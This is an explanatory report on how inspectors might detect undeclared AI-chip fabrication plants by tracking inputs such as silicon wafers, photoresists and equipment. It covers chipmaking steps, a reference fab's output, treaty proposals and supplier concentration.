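# Materials, consumables and equipment inputs as signatures of undeclared chip production

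## How a chip plant consumes its inputs, and why inspectors might watch them

Computer chips are made in fabrication plants, or fabs, which build circuits on thin discs of very pure silicon called wafers. Some fabs make AI chips, which are specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Several research groups have proposed international agreements under which states would limit or declare their production of AI chips, so that no state could secretly build up the computing power for dangerous AI systems. A state that joined could still cheat by running an undeclared fab, one hidden from the agreement's inspectors.

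An undeclared fab has to obtain wafers, chemicals, gases, machines and spare parts, and very few companies make some of these. A flow or purchase is a signature of an undeclared fab if it is more likely when such a fab exists than when none does. Most of these inputs also go into chips for phones and cars, so some signatures are much weaker than others. A signature's strength depends largely on where the input enters the process and how often.

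### From wafer to chip

A fab builds its chips in layers, and nearly every layer goes through the same cycle. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes it. The plant starts with a polished wafer, typically 300 mm across. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor, usually by letting gases react at the surface. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine then projects ultraviolet light onto the resist through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. Most fabs use positive resist. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) explains that this type becomes more soluble where the light strikes it. A developer washes those areas away, and an etch tool removes the film exposed in the gaps, either with gases (dry etching)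 or in a chemical bath (wet etching). The plant strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and starts the next layer.

Between some of the cycles, ion implantation shoots electrically charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, and chemical mechanical planarization polishes the surface flat with a slurry. Once the transistors are in place, the same cycle builds the metal wiring above them. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers and takes hundreds of steps to make, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's advanced lithography machines. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that become chips, and another plant usually tests and packages them. For an AI chip, packaging includes mounting stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor.

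Lithography machines come in two main families. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm from gas lasers and focus it with lenses. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, which glass absorbs, so they rely on mirrors in a vacuum. The wavelength limits how fine a pattern the machine can print. The usual rule is:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in. The factor k₁ depends on the process and in practice stays near 0.3. The best DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, have an NA of 1.35, so the rule gives a half-pitch of about 43 nm. A standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33 and reaches about 12 nm. Chipmakers therefore use EUV for the layers with the smallest features and DUV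 for the others.

A plant without EUV can still print patterns finer than 43 nm by splitting one layer into two or four rounds of patterning. Each round adds deposition and etching, and often more resist and another mask. A hidden fab without EUV, the most conspicuous machine in the industry, would therefore use more ordinary materials per wafer.

### What grows with output and what does not

The industry gives the size of a fab in wafer starts per month, a wafer start being one blank wafer entering production. For anything the plant uses up wafer by wafer, consumption is roughly:

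use per month = wafer starts × passes per wafer × quantity per pass

A plant with 10,000 wafer starts a month and 100 patterned layers per wafer would coat wafers with resist a million times a month. The same calculation works for process gases and cleaning chemicals, with different numbers of passes. It is less exact for consumable parts, the tool components that wear out and need replacing on a schedule, because their wear depends on running hours as well as on wafers. An inspector who knows how much a plant consumes can work backwards to estimate its wafer starts. This requires knowing the number of passes and the quantity used per pass, which vary between processes and which chipmakers guard closely.

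Unlike consumables, tools are something the plant buys once. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* puts the cost of a new fab at $10–20 billion, with equipment making up 70–80% of that, or $7–16 billion. There are dozens of kinds of machine, and prices range from $5–10 million apiece to nearly $400 million for an EUV machine. Orders of that size are hard to miss, but they come before the first chip and then stop. If a state bought its tools before the agreement took effect, the only equipment purchases left for inspectors to see are spare parts.

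The number of masks a fab buys depends on how many chip designs it makes. Each design needs a set with at least one mask for each patterned layer, and the same set can pattern a hundred wafers or many thousands. A hidden fab that made a single AI chip design for years would buy few masks, and inspectors could learn almost nothing about its production volume from its orders.

Li writes that making a wafer of working chips can take more than three months from design to production, so materials start arriving at a new plant well before finished chips leave it. Inspectors who noticed the first deliveries would have some warning.

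### The reference fab

Comparing inputs requires a plant of known size. The reference fab is an imagined undeclared fab that starts 10,000 wafers of 300 mm a month and makes one product, a die of 814 mm². That is the size of the processor in Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The standard estimate of how many such dies fit on a wafer is:

N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term, the wafer's area divided by the die's, is 86.8. The second subtracts about 23.4 for the dies that the round edge cuts off, leaving 63 candidates. If half of them work, each wafer yields between 31 and 32 good dies, and 120,000 wafers a year yield about 3.8 million.

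The 50% yield is an assumption, and the number of good dies is proportional to it. A 25% yield would mean 1.9 million good dies a year, and an 80% yield about 6 million.

For comparison, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Many of those chips are weaker than an H100, so it is more useful to count in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put annual growth in capacity at 2.6-fold. If that pace held from January, the stock at the end of 2026 is about 40 million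 H100-equivalents.

| | Reference fab | Plant a tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Good dies per year | 3.8 million | 380,000 |
| Share of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 | 19% | 1.9% |
| Share of a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents | about 10% | about 1% |
| Time to make 10,000 good dies | 1 day | 10 days |

These shares are rough, because most of Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They also rest on assumptions that favour a cheat. Every good die counts as a working H100, which assumes that the hidden plant has mastered a five-nanometre-class process and has enough memory. At five stacks per chip, the reference fab would need about 19 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory a year, and three companies make nearly all of it.

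Even so, the small plant is not negligible. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and a plant with 1,000 wafer starts a month would make more than half of that in a year. A hidden plant's importance also depends on how fast the rest of the industry grows. The capacity that the industry adds each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, and if that continues, the share held by a plant of fixed size will soon be negligible. An agreement that capped production would stop that growth, and the hidden plant's share would then rise every year.

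### How inputs entered proposals for AI agreements

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how inspectors might check a register of AI chips and the machines that make them. A state could evade the register by under-reporting a declared fab's output or by installing undeclared machines there. To detect either, Baker proposes that inspectors monitor the fab's purchasing. If the whole fab is secret, they would instead monitor suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or machines, look for construction using satellites and other intelligence, and resolve suspicions through challenge inspections, which are visits to specific suspect sites.

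Baker presents this as a demonstration that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation. The nuclear record Baker reviews is a reason for modest hopes. The International Atomic Energy Agency has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. Three of these investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and none began through the agency's ordinary procedures. In almost all of these cases, however, the agency's stronger inspection powers, which a state must accept separately, were not in force. Sales data on chip inputs would probably also be one source of tips among several.

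*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers inspections of declared fabs. Inspectors would compare a plant's real capacity with its declared capacity, and a discrepancy might point to production that bypasses customs. The paper concedes that inspectors without highly specialised training may not recognise a violation even when they see one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more sceptical in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Among dozens of mechanisms, they list the tracking of raw materials and component parts by intelligence agencies and an international body. They rate its feasibility "Medium" and estimate that it would take one to three years to put in place. "Medium" means that the mechanism needs some new technology, but probably no more than 200 experts could develop in a year. The estimate assumes political will on the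 scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of their ratings. They also doubt whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. They consider financial intelligence, which would include tracking spending on such materials, more feasible, rating it "High" and estimating that it would take less than a year to put in place.

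Their doubt about specificity is fair, since almost nothing that enters a fab is specific to AI. But an inspector looking for a hidden plant needs only to find a quantity that the country's known users cannot explain. Material-balance accounting, which compares what declared fabs receive with what they use and still hold, could in principle make even a common chemical useful as evidence.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, want to restrict inputs as well as observe them, including silicon wafers and EUV machines. They rate the readiness of these controls as medium and that of watching for new fab construction as high. If construction is much easier to spot, the case for watching inputs rests on the plants that satellites would miss, which are fabs already running when the agreement began and production lines hidden inside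 declared fabs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty article under which a technical body monitors AI chip plants and "key inputs to chip production" to prevent an unmonitored supply chain from forming. The draft leaves much of the detail to annexes. Its commentary gives EUV machines as the example of a key input. Monitoring would begin with memory, the fabrication of processor dies and the steps after it, and this starting list does not include resists or gases. The draft is stricter about equipment than chips, since chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, while equipment sales need the consensus of the agreement's executive council. Chips age within a few years, but a state that acquired a production line and then left the agreement could keep making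 chips for many more.

Whether any of this is urgent is disputed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a plant able to make frontier AI chips is today too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years. This will change as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because a smaller and simpler plant will then be enough. Even then, they think a fab would be easier to find than a hidden data centre, so undetected data centres would defeat an agreement first. They add that tracking chipmaking equipment would strengthen the controls.

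A state that needs 100,000 good dies must process about 3,200 wafers, which takes the reference fab ten days and a plant a tenth its size a little over three months. If better algorithms cut the need to 10,000 dies, a plant starting only 100 wafers a month could meet it in about the same three months, while using wafers, resist and gas at a hundredth of the reference fab's rate. Purchases that small would be far harder to pick out from ordinary trade. The number of tools would not fall in the same proportion, because even a tiny fab needs at least one machine of nearly every kind. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's preference for tracking equipment.

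Their judgement that covert fabs are infeasible today is most convincing for a country that starts from nothing. A country that already has chip plants, trained engineers and a stock of machines could hide part of what it has, so an agreement can't rely on the difficulty of building from scratch to prevent this.

### Five tests for an input

**Necessity.** An input is necessary if a plant can't make the chips without it, even with a poorer substitute. A state that cheats for strategic reasons can bear costs that would ruin a company, so it may use substitutes that a company would reject. For example, IAPS reports that Chinese firms make some AI chips with older DUV machines instead of EUV machines, at lower quality and in smaller numbers. An inspector who watched only for EUV machines would miss such a plant.

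**Specificity** is the degree to which an input is used only in the kind of chip production that inspectors care about. Its opposite is cover demand, the legitimate use that could hide a diverted quantity. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 2% chance that a country has a hidden fab, then learns of a purchase that is four times as likely if the fab exists. The odds rise from 1 to 49 to 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. That might justify a question to the government, but hardly an accusation. If ordinary buyers place the same order every week, the purchase is about as likely without a hidden fab as with one, and the inspector learns almost nothing. Specificity also varies by country. An OECD mapping found that five economies hold most of the world's wafer fabrication capacity. A shipment of photoresist that passes unnoticed in one of them would stand out in a country with no chip industry.

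When a few companies make most of the world's supply of an input, inspectors have fewer companies to ask about unusual orders. The suppliers' location matters as much as their number, because suppliers in states that support the agreement can report an unusual order, but one inside the cheating state will not. A state that plans to cheat therefore has a strong reason to develop its own supplier.

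**Storability.** A state can openly stockpile an input that keeps for years before the agreement begins, leaving no later purchases for inspectors to detect. If the input spoils within months, the plant has to keep buying it for as long as it runs.

An inspector can tell how large a hidden plant is and whether it is still running only from inputs whose consumption rises and falls with wafer starts. A one-off purchase shows at most that somebody could make chips.

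An input that does well on some of these tests tends to do badly on others. An EUV machine does very well on specificity and concentration, since only ASML makes it, but it is a single purchase that lasts for years, and a determined state can do without it. Blank wafers are nearly the opposite. Every chip is made on one and the number used follows output exactly, but almost every other chipmaker in the world buys them too.

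## Silicon wafers as a limit on how many chips can be made

No fab can produce more chips than fit on the wafers it receives. An inspector who counts a fab's wafers can therefore put an upper limit on its output, even if the fab keeps its process secret. This limit holds only if inspectors know about all the wafers, which depends partly on how hard wafers are to make and who makes them.

### From polysilicon to a polished disc

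Wafers start as polysilicon, which is silicon with almost every other element removed. Silicon straight from the smelter is about 98% pure. Refiners turn it into a gaseous compound, distil out the impurities and break the compound down into solid silicon. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' trade body, told the US Commerce Department that chips need silicon at least 99.999999999% pure, which allows at most one foreign atom in a hundred billion. Wafer makers set how well silicon conducts by adding a trace of boron or phosphorus, sometimes one atom in tens of millions, and stray atoms would change that conductivity. Solar cells tolerate much less pure silicon and use nearly 98% of the world's polysilicon. Chip-grade polysilicon can cost up to 30 times as much to produce, and two companies, Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in the United States, supply about three-quarters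 of it.

Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, but a wafer has to be a single crystal. The German wafer maker Siltronic describes the usual way to grow one, the Czochralski process. A furnace melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible, and a machine dips a pencil-thin seed crystal into the melt, then slowly pulls it upwards while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its atomic pattern. An ingot for 300 mm wafers can be about two metres long and weigh about 270 kg. The melt temperature, rotation and pulling speed need precise control. Even then, the equipment maker MKS notes in *Silicon Wafer Production*, Czochralski silicon contains some oxygen and carbon, and the added boron or phosphorus does not spread perfectly evenly. The float-zone method, which uses no crucible, gives purer crystals, but Siltronic uses it only for wafers up to 200 mm.

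A web of fine wire then cuts the ingot into hundreds of wafers at once. Machines round the brittle edges, and lapping, which grinds both faces between rotating plates, takes about ten micrometres off each side. According to MKS's *Single Crystal Silicon Wafer Manufacturing*, lapping typically leaves a surface that is flat to within 2.5 micrometres. That is much too uneven for advanced lithography, where a projected image stays sharp only over a depth of roughly λ/NA², or about 120 nm for a standard EUV machine. The machine can tilt the wafer to follow a gentle slope, but it can't correct for bumps within the area of a single exposure. Acid or alkali therefore etches away the damaged surface, and plates polish both faces to a mirror finish.

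Wafers for processors usually get an extra layer of silicon, grown by a process called epitaxy. A reactor heats the polished wafer while gas flows over it, and a thin, nearly defect-free film grows on top, continuing the crystal structure of the wafer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association says that wafer making takes years to perfect and uses much of the same specialised equipment as chipmaking. A state without a wafer industry would therefore have trouble building one in secret to supply a hidden fab.

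### Which wafers can carry chips

Prime wafers meet a chipmaker's full specification for products and come in polished and epitaxial versions. Fabs also use large numbers of wafers that never become chips. Before processing product wafers in a tool, they run test wafers through it to measure film thickness or count stray particles. They use other wafers that never become chips to fill empty slots in furnaces that treat many wafers together, so that heat and gas flow evenly. Reclaim companies strip the films off used wafers, then polish and return the wafers for reuse until they become too thin.

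| Type | Main use | Saleable chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Prime, polished | Memory, including high-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| Prime, epitaxial | Processors and power chips | Yes |
| Test | Checking and filling tools | Not normally |
| Reclaimed | Mostly test work again | Not normally |

Companies don't normally make chips on test wafers because they would lose far more money in failed chips than they saved on the wafers. A test wafer is still a disc of single-crystal silicon, but it may be less flat or carry more particles than a prime wafer. A state that can accept a poor yield might use test wafers anyway, and inspectors who counted only prime wafers would miss this production.

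The reference fab would use epitaxial wafers for its processor dies. The memory beside each processor needs wafers too. An H100 carries five stacks of eight memory dies. If a memory die measures about 100 mm², some 640 fit on a wafer, and the memory for 3.8 million processors takes at least 236,000 polished wafers a year, about twice what the reference fab itself uses. A state that also hid its memory production would have to account for roughly 30,000 wafers a month in total, and more because some memory dies would fail.

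### The bound and what loosens it

The ceiling on output is:

good dies ≤ wafers supplied × dies per wafer × yield

Each wafer holds 63 of the reference fab's dies. Yield is usually a trade secret, but it can't exceed 100%, so 1,000 missing wafers would make at most 63,000 good dies. At a 50% yield, they would make 31,500. To rule out a secret batch of 10,000 good dies, inspectors would need to account for all but 158 wafers, which would fit in seven standard boxes of 25.

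The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends on the design. Halving the die's area more than doubles the number, from 63 to about 140, because smaller dies waste less silicon at the wafer's round edge. Each smaller chip is less powerful, so the total computing power changes much less than the number of chips does. If inspectors don't know what a plant is making, they would do better to limit the area of silicon, which is about 70,700 mm² per wafer for any design, than the number of chips.

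Some wafers are used for tests or scrapped, so the number supplied sets a ceiling that is higher than real output. A declared fab could also divert wafers by reporting them as scrap. If it started 100,000 wafers a month and overstated its scrap by one percentage point, it would gain 1,000 unrecorded wafers a month, enough for the plant a tenth the size of the reference fab to make 380,000 good dies a year. The agreement could require fabs to keep broken and rejected wafers until an inspector has counted them, though operators would dislike storing them.

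A wafer can yield chips only once, because it is then cut up, so reclaim does not in itself remove the limit on chip production, even though one wafer can go through the tools many times. But a fab could record a batch as sent for reclaim and turn it into chips instead, or buy reclaimed wafers that don't appear in the records of any supplier of new wafers. Calculating the limit therefore requires records from reclaim companies as well. The limit also fails if the state has an old stock of wafers or a wafer plant that inspectors don't know about.

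### The world's supply

SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials, put wafer shipments in the second quarter of 2026 at 3,573 million square inches. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so this equals about 32.6 million such wafers in the quarter, or nearly 11 million a month. The reference fab's 10,000 wafers a month are about 0.1% of that.

The world total also varies too much from quarter to quarter to reveal a hidden plant. Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026) gives 3,756 million square inches for the third quarter, the highest of any quarter since at least the start of 2020. The increase from the second quarter was about 560,000 wafers a month, enough for 56 reference fabs.

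The figure of 11 million is only a rough estimate of the supply of 300 mm wafers. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Shipment Statistics* covers every diameter from one inch to twelve, so part of the area is smaller wafers that the reference fab could not use. If 300 mm wafers made up three-quarters of the area, the fab's share would rise to 0.12%. The count includes new test wafers, and its stated coverage does not mention reclaimed ones. It also relies on data from SEMI's member companies, which leaves out most Chinese production. That production is substantial. TrendForce's *China's 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (2026) reports that one Chinese firm, ESWIN, now sells more than a million 300 mm wafers a month.

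The same gap probably explains why published market shares disagree. The think tank Silverado, in *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026), gives these shares for 2024, across all diameters:

| Company | Headquarters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shin-Etsu | Japan | 29% |
| SUMCO | Japan | 19% |
| GlobalWafers | Taiwan | 14% |
| SK Siltron | South Korea | 12% |
| Siltronic | Germany | 11% |

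The five companies' shares add up to 85%. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts the six largest producers' share at 92%, but Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that the same five companies meet only about 75% of world demand. The 75% figure fits better with data from the investment research firm Bernstein, which Silverado cites. In those data, Chinese firms held 28% of world capacity in 2025, up from 3% in 2020, although capacity is not the same as sales.

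Five companies hold three-quarters of the market, which is still useful to an inspector because wafer makers know their customers well. Siltronic sells mainly to chipmakers directly. Growers need the chipmaker's specification before they start a crystal, because pulling the crystal fixes the wafer's resistivity and crystal orientation. The two companies then have to test and approve the product together. An unknown buyer who wanted 10,000 epitaxial wafers a month would have to go through all of this, and the supplier would surely notice. But if a declared fab raised its usual order by the same amount, the increase would look like ordinary business growth.

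### Marks and boxes

Wafer makers mark each wafer early on, usually by engraving a small code with a laser. Siltronic says its marks generally show the supplier, some technical information and an individual wafer number. Chipmakers want this for quality control, so that if a batch of chips fails, they can trace every die back to the machines that shaped its wafer. Before shipping, the supplier gathers the wafer's inspection data, going back to the growth of the crystal, then seals the wafers in two bags and labels the package with the customer and part number. Inside automated fabs, wafers travel in closed carriers of 25, and software logs each carrier from tool to tool.

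An agreement could use these records with few new methods. Inspectors at a declared fab could pick some boxes, read the marks and ask the supplier whether it sold those wafers to that fab. If the supplier had sold them to someone else, or had no record of them, the fab would have to explain. Inspectors could also start from a list of delivered wafers and ask to see them, or the production records showing what happened to them. They could check a sample and estimate statistically how much they might have missed.

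Counting wafers also avoids the measurement errors that meters and scales introduce for liquids and gases. In a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, a 1% error in measuring a gas could hide the amount needed for 1,000 wafers. An exact count of the wafers would show that those 1,000, or 40 boxes, were missing.

However, the marks were designed to help honest companies find faults, so a forger could easily engrave a false number. Polishing can remove a shallow mark. A wafer maker inside the cheating state could use the same numbers twice or leave some wafers unnumbered. The mark sits at the wafer's edge or on its back, so once the dies are sawn apart, they carry nothing that leads back to the wafer. Inspectors who seized a suspicious AI chip would need the fab's own records to learn which wafer it came from.

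### Wafers and the five tests

Wafers are about as necessary to chip production as an input can be. A cheat couldn't get around this by using smaller wafers, because a production line built for 300 mm wafers can't simply switch to 200 mm ones. Counting product wafers also gives the plant's wafer starts directly, while estimating them from photoresist or gas would require process details that chipmakers guard.

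Wafer purchases are not specific enough to reveal undeclared chip production. Counting only epitaxial wafers narrows the search a little, but these also go into power chips and ordinary processors. TrendForce reports that Lion Microelectronics, one of the smaller Chinese suppliers, sold 515,500 epitaxial wafers of 300 mm in the first half of 2026. That is about 86,000 a month, more than eight times what the reference fab needs. In a country with a large chip industry, wafer purchases are therefore much more useful for checking the accounts of declared fabs than for finding a secret one.

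The concentration of wafer suppliers strongly favoured detection until recently. Silverado notes that five firms outside China made 98% of the world's 300 mm wafers in 2021. The choice of suppliers has changed little for a hidden plant in Japan or Germany. In China, however, local production was forecast to meet 45% of demand for 300 mm wafers in 2025, and a fab that bought from a domestic supplier would leave no import record.

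An undeclared producer could also stockpile wafers, because silicon does not spoil and a plant can clean off the contamination that slowly builds up on the polished surface. The reference fab uses 120,000 wafers a year, which contain about 15 tonnes of silicon and fill 4,800 boxes. SEMI (2026) reports that the industry's 2025 shipments brought in $11.4 billion for 12,973 million square inches, which works out to about $96 for the area of a 300 mm wafer. At that price, a year's stockpile would cost less than $12 million. Epitaxial wafers for advanced chips cost more, and TrendForce reports that the largest suppliers raised prices for wafers used in AI chips by 18–22% in May 2026. Even at three times the average price, a year's wafers would cost about $35 million, well under 1% of the cost of the plant's equipment.

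## Photoresists and the few firms that make them

Unlike wafers, photoresist spoils in storage, so a hidden fab has to keep buying it. Three Japanese companies make most of the resist for EUV lithography, and they work closely with the fabs that buy it. A month's supply would fit in a van, so inspectors would learn more from these companies than from searching cargo.

### How a chemically amplified resist works

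Fabs print most of their fine layers with chemically amplified resists (CARs), which have three main ingredients dissolved in a solvent. The polymer forms the film, and side groups on its chains stop it from dissolving in the developer. The photoacid generator (PAG) releases a strong acid when exposed to light. The quencher is a base that neutralises some of this acid. *Unraveling the Reaction Mechanisms in a Chemically Amplified EUV Photoresist* (Galleni, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model EUV resist that was 75.6% polymer, 17.3% PAG and 7.1% quencher by weight, excluding the solvent.

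The resist goes through four steps:

1. Coating. A machine pours a puddle of resist onto the wafer and spins it at high speed. As Semiconductor Engineering's *Improving EUV Process Efficiency* explains, the excess flies off the sides. A short bake dries the thin film that remains.
2. Exposure. The lithography machine projects the pattern onto the film, and PAG molecules in the bright areas release acid.
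3. Baking. Heat lets the acid cut the protective side groups off the polymer. The acid is a catalyst, so each molecule survives the reaction and goes on to cut many more groups. This is the amplification.
4. Development. A water-based alkaline solution dissolves the polymer that has lost its side groups and leaves the rest.

Amplification makes up for weak light, but the acid drifts as it works and blurs the pattern. Resist makers therefore add more quencher for EUV, according to *XUV Absorption Spectroscopy and Photoconversion of a Tin-Oxo Cage Photoresist*. The resist then needs more light, which slows down a very expensive machine. Murashige (2023), in *Trends in High-End Photoresists*, describes a three-way trade-off between resolution, edge smoothness and sensitivity.

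EUV makes the chemistry harder to control. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, chance differences in where they land leave rough edges on the printed pattern. Each absorbed photon also knocks an electron out of a molecule. That electron frees others, and together they trigger much of the chemistry that follows.

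It is hard to predict how a new ingredient will behave in a resist. Holzmeier, van Setten and colleagues (2026), in *More is not always better*, tested a fluorine-rich photoacid generator that absorbs EUV light unusually well. They exposed its vapour to light at the wavelength EUV machines use and identified the fragments by mass. Only 3.1% of the ion signal came from intact molecules, and the ingredient proved unsuitable because none of the main ways the molecule broke apart produced what the resist needs to form its acid. A state could find the general recipe for a resist in the scientific literature, but it would need a long series of experiments to make one that prints reliably.

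### Metal-oxide and dry resists

Metal-oxide resists replace the polymer and PAG with a metal compound, usually of tin. Light makes the exposed areas link into a hard network, and the developer removes the unexposed areas. Tin-oxide resists absorb EUV light about five times as efficiently as CARs, according to figures from Inpria, the company that developed them, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. They also lose less detail to drifting acid. But Murashige warns that any metal left on the wafer can cause defects.

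Fabs can spin some metal-oxide resists onto the wafer as a liquid, using much the same equipment as for CARs. Lam Research, an American toolmaker, instead grows a dry resist from gas. *Recent efforts of vapour-phase strategies for EUV resist* (Chu, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which a tin compound reacts with water vapour in a chamber at 70 °C to form the film on the wafer. A gas or plasma can also replace the liquid developer.

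A hidden fab using dry resist would buy no liquid resist for those layers, so inspectors who watched only the usual resist makers would miss it. It would still need the tin compounds and the special deposition chambers, both of which also have few suppliers. Murashige names Entegris and Gelest as Lam's partners for the raw materials.

This gap is minor for now. Metal-oxide resists have struggled to win much of the EUV market, and chipmakers still tend to use CARs, as LaPedus reported in *The Latest News In Lithography* in mid-2026. That could change soon, because JSR, the Japanese resist maker that owns Inpria, planned to start mass-producing metal-oxide resist in South Korea in 2026 for memory made by Samsung and SK hynix.

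### Grades and the machines they fit

Makers design each resist for a particular wavelength, so an order for resist shows what kind of lithography machine the buyer has. The g-line and i-line grades are named after two wavelengths of light from a mercury lamp, and the KrF and ArF grades after the gases in DUV lasers, krypton fluoride and argon fluoride. The market shares below are estimates from MarketPublishers' *Global Photoresist (PR) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* (2026).

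| Grade | Wavelength | Typical use | Share of 2025 market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 436 and 365 nm | Older chips, thick films, packaging | 24.6% |
| KrF | 248 nm | Mature chips, larger features on advanced chips, flash memory | 25.5% |
| ArF, dry | 193 nm | Mature processors and specialty chips | Part of the remaining 12.6% |
| ArF immersion | 193 nm, through water | Chips from the 28 nm class down, and many layers of more advanced chips | 26.1% |
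| EUV | 13.5 nm | The finest layers of the most advanced chips | 11.2% |

The reference fab would need several of these grades. Its orders for i-line or KrF resist would reveal almost nothing, since makers of car chips buy the same products.

ArF immersion resist is more informative, especially about a plant without EUV machines. Such a plant prints its finest layers in several rounds, so it may use an unusual amount of this resist per wafer. Inspectors who knew a declared fab's wafer count and resist purchases could look for a high ratio of resist to wafers. They would learn much less from the total quantity alone, because ArF immersion is the largest grade in the market by value.

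EUV resist has fewer potential buyers than any other photoresist, because it is of little use without access to an EUV machine. Semiconductor Digest lists five companies that use EUV in high-volume production: Samsung, Intel, TSMC, SK hynix and Micron. Research centres and a few newcomers also buy EUV resist, but an order from anyone else would need explaining. Such an order still wouldn't prove that the buyer was making AI chips, since phone processors use the same grade and ordinary memory chips have one to three EUV layers.

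### Who makes resists

Published figures for the Japanese share of the market range from 73% to more than 95%, mostly because sources count different things.

Mizuho Bank estimated that Japanese makers held 73% of the market for resists of all grades in 2022, measured by volume. *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* (Patel, 2021) gave about 75%, and Tom's Hardware gives roughly 80%. Measuring by value gives more weight to the expensive grades, in which Japanese companies are strongest. MarketPublishers reports that the six largest makers of chip resists held 84.6% of the market in 2024, but the leading firms it names include Qnity of the United States and Dongjin of South Korea, so this figure is not a national share.

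For EUV resist alone, sources usually count three companies: JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) and Shin-Etsu Chemical. Tom's Hardware puts their combined share at nearly 85% of production volume. Digital Today cites an estimate of about 90% in 2025 from the research firm QYResearch and one of more than 95% from another outlet. The count of three leaves out Fujifilm, which supplied the EUV resist that Galleni and colleagues tested. Including this fourth Japanese company would raise the combined share.

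An inspector could therefore cover most of the world's EUV resist with the sales records of three companies, and nearly all of it with those of perhaps half a dozen. These companies are based in Japan, South Korea and the United States. A state outside those three countries could hardly buy EUV resist without one of the companies knowing. Supply of the older grades is less concentrated. Chinese makers have made progress with i-line and KrF resists, but domestic supply of ArF and EUV resist remains below 5%.

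These shares are counted by company, regardless of where the factories are. Photoresist that Shin-Etsu makes in Taiwan counts toward the Japanese market share but does not appear in Japan's export records.

The ingredients of photoresists may come from even fewer companies than the resists themselves. Murashige describes a newer kind of CAR in which the PAG is chemically attached to the polymer. Its ingredient suppliers need a separate reactor for each ingredient to avoid contamination, and resist makers want small batches of many varieties. Few companies would invest in that for so small a market. Murashige gives no market shares for the ingredients, so it is an inference that fewer companies make them. The inference doesn't apply to the most common solvent, propylene glycol methyl ether acetate, which many other industries use.

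### How much resist the reference fab would use

With 15 EUV layers per wafer and 1 ml of resist per coat, the reference fab's monthly use is:

10,000 wafers × 15 coats × 1 ml = 150 litres

The figure of 1 ml is reasonable but may be somewhat high. *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size* (Li, Lehmann and Greene, 2005) found that 0.4–0.5 ml was enough for runny resists and 0.9–1.0 ml for thicker ones. EUV films are very thin, which suggests a runny resist and the lower figure. But many fabs still used 200 mm wafers in 2005. If the tests did too, covering a 300 mm wafer to the same depth would take 2.25 times the lower figure, or about 0.9–1.1 ml.

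Fifteen EUV layers is plausible for the reference fab's five-nanometre-class process. Patel wrote that TSMC's next generation, N3, would need more than 20 EUV exposures per wafer. Digital Today reports that 2 nm processes have over 30% more EUV layers than 3 nm ones, and expects more than 30 layers at 1.4 nm.

| EUV layers per wafer | Litres a month at 0.4 ml per coat | Litres a month at 1 ml per coat |
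|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 150 |
| 20 | 80 | 200 |
| 30 | 120 | 300 |

Actual purchases would be higher, because fabs also coat test wafers, flush their pipes, and strip and recoat wafers that print badly. Only about a five-hundredth of the resist stays on the wafer, since the machine pours 1 ml and a 30 nm film on a 300 mm wafer has a volume of about 2 microlitres. Two fabs with the same output could therefore buy very different amounts of resist.

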